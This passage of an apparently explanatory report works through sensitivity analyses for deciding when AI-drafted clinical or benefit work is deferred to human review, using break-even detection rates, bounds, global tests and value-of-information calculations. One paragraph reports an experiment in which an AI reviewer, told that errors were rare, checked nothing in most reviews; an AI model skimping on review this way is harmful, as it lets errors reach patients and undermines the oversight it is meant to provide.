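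error rate = reliance × (1 − AI accuracy)

In the simulation, an inexperienced nurse with a complex task needs 89% AI accuracy to keep errors below 10%, and 78% to keep them below 20%. The 95% interval for the first figure is only 88% to 90%, but this precision comes mainly from the formula, which would give 90% without any data if nurses followed every recommendation.

The formula also assumes that nurses are always right when they reject the AI's advice. In a version without this assumption, experienced nurses with simple tasks cannot get errors below 10% with any AI system if their own judgement is right 70% of the time or less. In another version, nurses can recognise and correct wrong recommendations. If they follow half as many wrong recommendations as in the main model, the accuracy the AI needs to keep an inexperienced nurse's errors below 20% on a complex task falls from 78% to 52%.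 The nine data points cannot show whether nurses would do this, because they don't separate agreement with right predictions from agreement with wrong ones.

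## Testing whether the conclusion depends on the assumed curve

An evaluator who has not measured the detection curve can still test how much a conclusion depends on it. Some tests take a few lines of arithmetic, and others need a simulation. It makes sense to start with the simple ones because they are sometimes enough to answer the question.

### Comparing whole curves

The simplest test is to repeat the calculation with several very different curves, including some for reviewers who are useless or harmful. The table shows the results for the three-band clinic, where a miss counts as much as 100 reviews (H = 100c) and other checks catch 30% of unsafe drafts.

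| Detection curve | Detection, medium | Detection, high | Net value, medium | Net value, high | Best bands to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | +2,700 | +6,500 | Both |
| Flat | 70% | 70% | +900 | +3,500 | Both |
| Rising | 50% | 90% | −300 | +5,500 | High only |
| Falling | 90% | 50% | +2,100 | +1,500 | Both |
| Equal to baseline | 30% | 30% | −1,500 | −500 | Neither |
| Worse than baseline | 20% | 20% | −2,100 | −1,500 | Neither |

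The case in the last row could occur if a pharmacist stopped checking replies that a nurse had already approved. The detection rate would then fall from 30% to 20%.

Deferring the high band is worthwhile under the first four curves, so the decision to defer it depends on whether the nurses have any lift and hardly at all on the curve's shape. The decision to defer the medium band depends on both.

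Swapping whole curves is better than changing their parameters one by one. The midpoint and steepness of a logistic detection curve can be correlated, and changing only one of them may produce a curve that nobody finds plausible. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, had a similar problem with a curve that relates air pollution to the risk of stroke. Its four parameters were highly correlated, so the researchers compared two extreme versions of the whole curve, one with a strong effect and one with a weak effect.

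### Finding the break-even rate

The break-even detection rate is the rate at which the net value of deferral is zero. If false alarms don't change, the required lift is c/(p(s)H), so the break-even rate is:

d(s) = b(s) + c / (p(s)H)

| Drafts deferred | Chance of being unsafe | Required lift | Break-even detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| High band | 20% | 5 points | 35% |
| Medium band | 4% | 25 points | 55% |
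| Both bands together | 8% | 12.5 points | 42.5% |
| Low band | 0.5% | 200 points | Impossible |

False alarms raise the break-even rates. If nurses wrongly stop an extra 10% of safe drafts, at 3 units each, the rates rise to about 36% in the high band, 62% in the medium band and 46% for both bands together.

A break-even rate is often easier to judge than a whole curve, because the clinic only has to decide whether its nurses do better than a single number. For instance, 14 catches in 20 planted errors give an interval of 48% to 85%. All of that interval is above the break-even rates for the high band and for both bands together, but only part of it is above the rate for the medium band.

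The clinic should calculate a separate break-even rate for each band it could drop, because an average can hide differences between bands. If nurses detected 30% of unsafe drafts in the medium band and 50% in the high band, their average would be exactly 42.5%, but the clinic would gain 1,500 units if it stopped reviewing the medium band.

No reviewer could make the clinic's low band worth deferring. Even a perfect reviewer would break even only if about 1.4% of the low-scoring drafts were unsafe, and the estimated risk is 0.5%. The conclusion therefore depends on that estimate rather than on the detection curve. Lonkar's rule for financial documents has a similar limit, since a review isn't worthwhile at any level of confidence if it costs at least as much as the error it might prevent.

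*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a rule for checking such a claim. If skipping review is acceptable below an error rate of q, an evaluator needs about 3/q audits in a row with no errors, which is about 210 for the low band. At a true risk of 0.5%, the clinic would have only about a one in three chance of finding no unsafe drafts in 210 audits, so it would probably need a larger sample and a rule that tolerates a few errors.

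The same paper also proves that, for any detection curve, a reviewer who overrates the system that wrote the drafts will check less and let more errors through. In its experiment, the reviewer was an AI model. When the researchers told it that 3% of drafts had errors, although the true figure was 30%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. It looked something up in all 40 when they told it the true figure.

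### Bounding the value

The clinic may be able to say that detection lies somewhere between two curves without knowing where. Finding the best and worst cases is then easy. For a fixed queue of N drafts, and leaving out false alarms, the net value is:

V = Σ H p(s)(d(s) − b(s)) − cN

The value of deferring is linear in the detection curve. Raising detection at one score by a percentage point adds 0.01 × H p(s) for each draft with that score, regardless of the rest of the curve. This addition is never negative, so the lower edge of the range gives the lowest value and the upper edge gives the highest. The evaluator doesn't need to test the curves in between.

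Suppose the clinic believes that nurses detect 45% to 80% of unsafe drafts in the medium band and 55% to 90% in the high band.

| Drafts deferred | Net value at the lower edge | Net value at the upper edge |
|---|---|---|
| Medium band | −600 | +1,500 |
| High band | +2,000 | +5,500 |
| Both bands | +1,400 | +7,000 |

Deferring both bands is better than deferring nothing under every curve in this range, but it may be worse than deferring only the high band. If the clinic wants the highest guaranteed value, it should defer only the high band, which is worth at least 2,000 units. If it wants to limit its loss from a wrong choice, it should defer both, because reviewing the medium band loses at most 600 units, while leaving it out could forgo 1,500.

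An assumption about the curve's shape can narrow the range of possible values. Suppose the clinic knows only that nurses detect 70% of unsafe drafts in the queue overall, and it is confident that detection does not fall as risk rises. Detection in the medium band then cannot exceed 70%, so reviewing that band is worth at most 900 units. It could be worth as little as −2,100 units if nurses catch every unsafe draft in the high band but only 20% in the medium band.

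When the false-alarm curve is also uncertain, the worst case combines the lowest detection rate with the highest false-alarm rate. That may be too pessimistic, because a reviewer who becomes more reluctant to stop drafts will usually have more misses but fewer false alarms. The bounds should also allow for reviewers tiring when the queue is longer.

### Keeping the threshold or choosing it again

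When an evaluator changes the assumed curve, they can keep the old deferral threshold or choose the best one for the new curve. Keeping the old threshold shows what happens if the clinic is wrong about its nurses and doesn't notice, while choosing the best one shows how well the clinic could do if it knew the true curve.

Suppose the clinic assumes a flat detection rate of 70% and therefore defers both bands.

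| True curve | Value if the clinic keeps deferring both bands | Value if it chooses again | Cost of the wrong assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | +4,400 | +4,400 | 0 |
| Rising | +5,200 | +5,500 | 300 |
| Falling | +3,600 | +3,600 | 0 |
| Equal to baseline | −2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Worse than baseline | −3,600 | 0 | 3,600 |

A clinic that chooses again can always defer nothing, so the third column never falls below zero. Publishing only that column would hide the possibility of a loss. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, the corresponding difference is the amount that a rule saves by allowing for the reviewer's errors, which is 0.43 review units per day for a reviewer who is right 70% of the time.

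In the clinical-audit study, Chatrath and colleagues chose their thresholds again for each of five assumed success rates for human review. They tested 16 AI systems against 31 reliability targets, which gave 496 policies at each rate. A policy passed if results on 375 held-out cases supported its target with 95% confidence. The last two columns show the share of cases that two of the systems sent to review to meet a 76% target.

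| Assumed success of review | Policies that passed | Average share reviewed | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 318 | 76.3% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 85% | 472 | 65.1% | 49.9% | 29.6% |
| 90% | 469 | 53.0% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 95% | 467 | 44.6% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| 100% | 463 | 38.9% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

At the 80% rate, 311 policies sent every case to review. The researchers count these as passing "without deploying", because people check all of the system's work.

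The gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 in how much review they need also depends on how often review is assumed to succeed. It is 27 percentage points if review succeeds 80% of the time, 10 points at the main assumption of 90%, and less than 2 points if review is perfect. Sonnet 5 needs less review at every rate, so the ranking does not change.

Slightly fewer policies passed at the higher assumed success rates. Assuming a higher rate lets the procedure accept more automatic answers, and some of the resulting policies failed on the held-out cases. GPT-5.6-Luna, for example, met the 76% target at assumed rates of 80% and 90% but not at 85%.

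The researchers also kept each policy's threshold as chosen under the 90% assumption and calculated how low the success rate of review could fall before the policy missed the target. Sonnet 5's policy would need a success rate of at least 67.7%, GPT-5.4's 80.5%, and GPT-5.6-Luna's 89.0%, which is only one percentage point below the assumed rate. If review succeeded 80% of the time, GPT-5.4's existing policy would just miss the target, and a new policy could meet it only by sending 69% of cases to review instead of 39%. GLM-5.2's policy would fail even with perfect reviewers, because it sent only 10.9% of cases to review.

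The five rates, the lowest of which is 80%, don't include a reviewer who is no better than the system on the cases they receive. With such reviewers, reliability would stay at the system's own accuracy however many cases went to review. The systems alone were right on 66% to 76% of the cases used to choose the thresholds. Even the most accurate, at 75.7%, would narrowly miss the 76% target.

### Nine assumptions, one at a time

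Chohlas-Wood's simulation of food-benefit errors has the most extensive tests. From October 2027, US states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. In the simulation, 26 states and the District of Columbia start at or above that rate. Review guided by risk scores alone brings 25 of these 27 below 6%, compared with 19 for AI flags alone and 26 for the two combined. The sevenfold difference in cost between risk-score review and combined review is the median across the jurisdictions that both methods bring below 6%.

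Chohlas-Wood then varied nine assumptions one at a time, keeping the others at their main values. Four clearly affected the cost ratio.

| Assumption | Main value | Alternative | Cost of risk-score review relative to combined review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of an ordinary check | 50% | 80% | 2.8 |
| | | 90% | 2.5 |
| Time for an ordinary check | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 3.5 |
| | | 20 minutes | 14.0 |
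| Time to check an AI flag | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 8.0 |
| | | 10 minutes | 4.2 |
| Quality of the risk scores | Existing model | Much stronger signal | 4.0–4.7 |
| | | Scores reveal which cases contain errors | 3.0 |

Three more assumptions mainly affected how many of the 27 could get below 6%. Flags alone succeeded in 14 when AI could recognise a narrower set of errors, and in all 27 when it could recognise a broader set. When AI flagged 60% of the errors it could recognise instead of 80%, flags alone succeeded in 17 and combined review in 25. When reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors flagged to them instead of 80%, combined review succeeded in 24. Combined review is more vulnerable to failed corrections than to missed flags because reviewers don't search a flagged case any further, but they may still give an unflagged case an ordinary check.

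The other two assumptions concerned the order of work. Changing the order of flag checks did not change how many jurisdictions got below 6%. Following the risk ranking throughout and also searching the unflagged parts of flagged cases brought the District of Columbia below 6%, but usually cost more elsewhere.

Combined review was cheaper in most states in every test, which is good evidence that no single assumption produces the result. But Chohlas-Wood raised the success rate of ordinary checks without ever lowering it, and kept the share of flags that point to real errors at 80% throughout. If that share were 40%, reviewers would have to check twice as many flags for each real error. This would cost about as much as doubling the time per flag, which reduced the ratio to 4.2.

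### What one-at-a-time tests miss

Several small errors can together reverse a conclusion even if none of them would alone. In the clinic, the main estimates for the medium band are a 70% detection rate, a 30% baseline, a 4% risk and a miss that counts as much as 100 reviews. In the table, each of these is slightly less favourable.

| Change | Net value, medium band |
|---|---|
| None | +900 |
| Detection is 60% | +300 |
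| Baseline detection is 40% | +300 |
| Risk is 3% | +300 |
| A miss costs 80 reviews | +420 |
| Any two of these | −60 to −300 |
| All four | −780 |

Deferring the medium band passes all four tests that change a single input but fails every test that changes two. The inputs multiply one another, so the effect of changing one depends on the others. A nurse who catches fewer errors prevents less harm, and still less if there are fewer errors to catch or each error does less damage.

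The test should therefore vary reviewer skill, prevalence, calibration and costs together. The risk in the medium band might be 3% because the model is poorly calibrated and overstates it there. It might also be lower because the clinic has installed a better drafting model, which would produce fewer unsafe drafts in every band. If the number of unsafe drafts halved, the break-even rate would rise from 55% to 80% in the medium band but only from 35% to 40% in the high band. Nurses might also detect a smaller share of the remaining errors because of the low-prevalence effect.

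Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, explain the general problem with a geometric argument from Saltelli and Annoni's *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). The possible values of three uncertain inputs form a cube, with the main estimates at its centre. Changing one input at a time reaches the middle of each face but never a corner. All the tested points lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, which fills about half of it. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space, so one-at-a-time tests miss almost all of it.

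This matters for deferral because net value is linear in each input when the others are fixed. If each input has its own range, the worst case therefore always lies at a corner, where every input is at one end of its range. One-at-a-time tests don't cover these corners. The evaluator can find the worst case easily by setting every input to its least favourable value at once, as in the last row of the clinic's table.

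The same thing could happen in the food-benefit simulation if ordinary checks succeeded 80% of the time and took 5 minutes, and flags took 10 minutes to check. Made one at a time, these three changes leave risk-score review 2.8, 3.5 and 4.2 times as expensive as combined review, respectively. If their effects roughly multiply, making all three changes would lower the ratio to about 0.8, and risk-score review would become the cheaper method. Only a new simulation could show whether the effects multiply this way.

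Varying one input at a time is adequate for a linear model with no interactions between inputs, but few models are that simple. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and concluded that 42% had not explored their inputs properly. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026) found the same problem in research on real options analysis, a method for valuing the freedom to delay or change an investment. Fewer than 1% of papers in that field have titles, abstracts or keywords that mention global sensitivity analysis, which varies all the inputs together.

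Changing two inputs together is a partial solution. When the river study applied its model to new stations, it tested three levels of reviewer accuracy at each of three fixed review rates. When reviewers were right 80% of the time, its deferral system was not the best policy at any of the three rates. A grid like this shows how one pair of inputs interacts, but covering every pair of nine assumptions would take 36 grids, and those would still miss combinations of three or more.

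### Putting probabilities on the inputs

Bounds show which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. To estimate likelihood, the evaluator has to give each input a probability distribution, then draw values for all the inputs at once and calculate the net value, usually thousands of times. As a small example for the medium band, suppose detection is equally likely to be 50%, 70% or 90%, and the band is equally likely to contain 40, 60 or 80 unsafe drafts.

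| Unsafe drafts | Detection 50% | Detection 70% | Detection 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −700 | +100 | +900 |
| 60 | −300 | +900 | +2,100 |
| 80 | +100 | +1,700 | +3,300 |

If the two inputs are independent, all nine results are equally likely. The average is +900, and there is a 22% chance of a loss. Saltelli and colleagues call this step uncertainty analysis. Sensitivity analysis then asks which inputs are responsible for the spread. A common measure is the first-order sensitivity index:

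Sᵢ = Var(E[V | xᵢ]) / Var(V)

The numerator is the variance of the average result as input xᵢ changes, and the denominator is the total variance of the results. The index is therefore the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the evaluator learned the true value of xᵢ. Here it is 66% for detection and 29% for the number of unsafe drafts, and the remaining 5% comes from the interaction between them.

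Another method, Monte Carlo filtering, divides the results into successes and failures and compares their inputs. Both losses in the table occur when detection is 50%, one with 40 unsafe drafts and the other with 60. Kozlova and Yeomans recommend this method when the result is yes-or-no or depends on a threshold, as a deferral decision does.

The distributions should allow for correlated inputs. If detection were always 50% with 40 unsafe drafts, 70% with 60 and 90% with 80, the chance of a loss would rise from 22% to 33%. An estimated detection rate is also uncertain. Chatrath and colleagues recommend that evaluators who measure the success of review either carry that uncertainty through the calculation or replace the estimate with a lower confidence bound.

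### Whether a reviewer study is worth its cost

Measuring the detection curve takes time that the clinic could spend on reviews. Health economists compare the cost of a study with its benefit using value-of-information analysis. In their approach, information has value only if it might change a decision. Jackson and colleagues describe three measures:

- The expected value of perfect information is the average gain from learning every uncertain input before deciding.
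- The expected value of partial perfect information is the average gain from learning one input, or one group of inputs.
- The expected value of sample information is the average gain from a particular study, which will leave some uncertainty.

With its current information, the clinic should defer the medium band, because the average net value is +900. If it could learn both inputs first, it would avoid the losses of 700 and 300. Each has a one in nine chance, so perfect information is worth about 111 units per batch of 10,000 drafts.

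Almost all of this value comes from knowing the detection rate. If the clinic learned that detection was 50%, it would expect to lose 300 units by reviewing the band and would stop deferring it. The chance of that is one in three, so the information is worth 100 units. Learning the number of unsafe drafts is worth nothing, because even with only 40 of them the average net value is +100 and the clinic would still defer the band. This number accounts for 29% of the variance but cannot change the decision on its own. Learning it would still be useful if the clinic wanted only to estimate the net value, because the value of information would then be the reduction in variance.

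A real study would only estimate the detection rate. Suppose the clinic plants errors in medium-band drafts, each planted error takes as much work as five reviews, and the clinic will use the result for the next twelve batches.

| Planted errors | Stop reviewing the band if nurses catch | Expected gain over twelve batches | Cost of the study | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 or fewer | 280 | 50 | 230 |
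| 20 | 10 or fewer | 530 | 100 | 430 |
| 50 | 28 or fewer | 920 | 250 | 670 |
| 100 | 58 or fewer | 1,120 | 500 | 620 |

Of these four sizes, 50 planted errors is the best choice. Doubling the study to 100 would add 200 units of expected gain but cost another 250. If the clinic used the result for only one batch, none of the four studies would be worth doing. The figures assume that nurses find planted errors as hard to recognise as real ones.

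Delay can also reduce a study's value. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence* uses this method to plan a trial of a bladder test, and subtracts the loss from waiting for the results as well as the cost of the research. If the clinic stopped reviewing the medium band for one batch while it ran its study, it would lose an expected 900 units, more than the study's net gain, so it should keep reviewing the band.

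### What to report

Readers can repeat most of these tests themselves if they know the detection curve and its source, the baseline, the break-even rate and the result at zero lift. The source matters because a 70% rate could come from planted errors, an expert's guess or another hospital's study, and each would justify testing a different range. The result at zero lift shows how much the organisation would lose if its reviewers added nothing. Chatrath and colleagues state that their 90% rate is an assumption and give a break-even rate for each policy at their main target, but they do not report the result at zero lift.

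The clinic could report all of this in a short paragraph:

We assumed that nurses detect 70% of unsafe drafts at every risk score, because they caught 14 of 20 planted errors. We estimate that other checks would catch 30% of them without deferral. Deferring both bands breaks even if nurses detect 42.5% of the unsafe drafts, but deferring the medium band alone requires 55%. If nurses do no better than the other checks, the clinic will carry out 2,000 reviews and prevent no additional harm.
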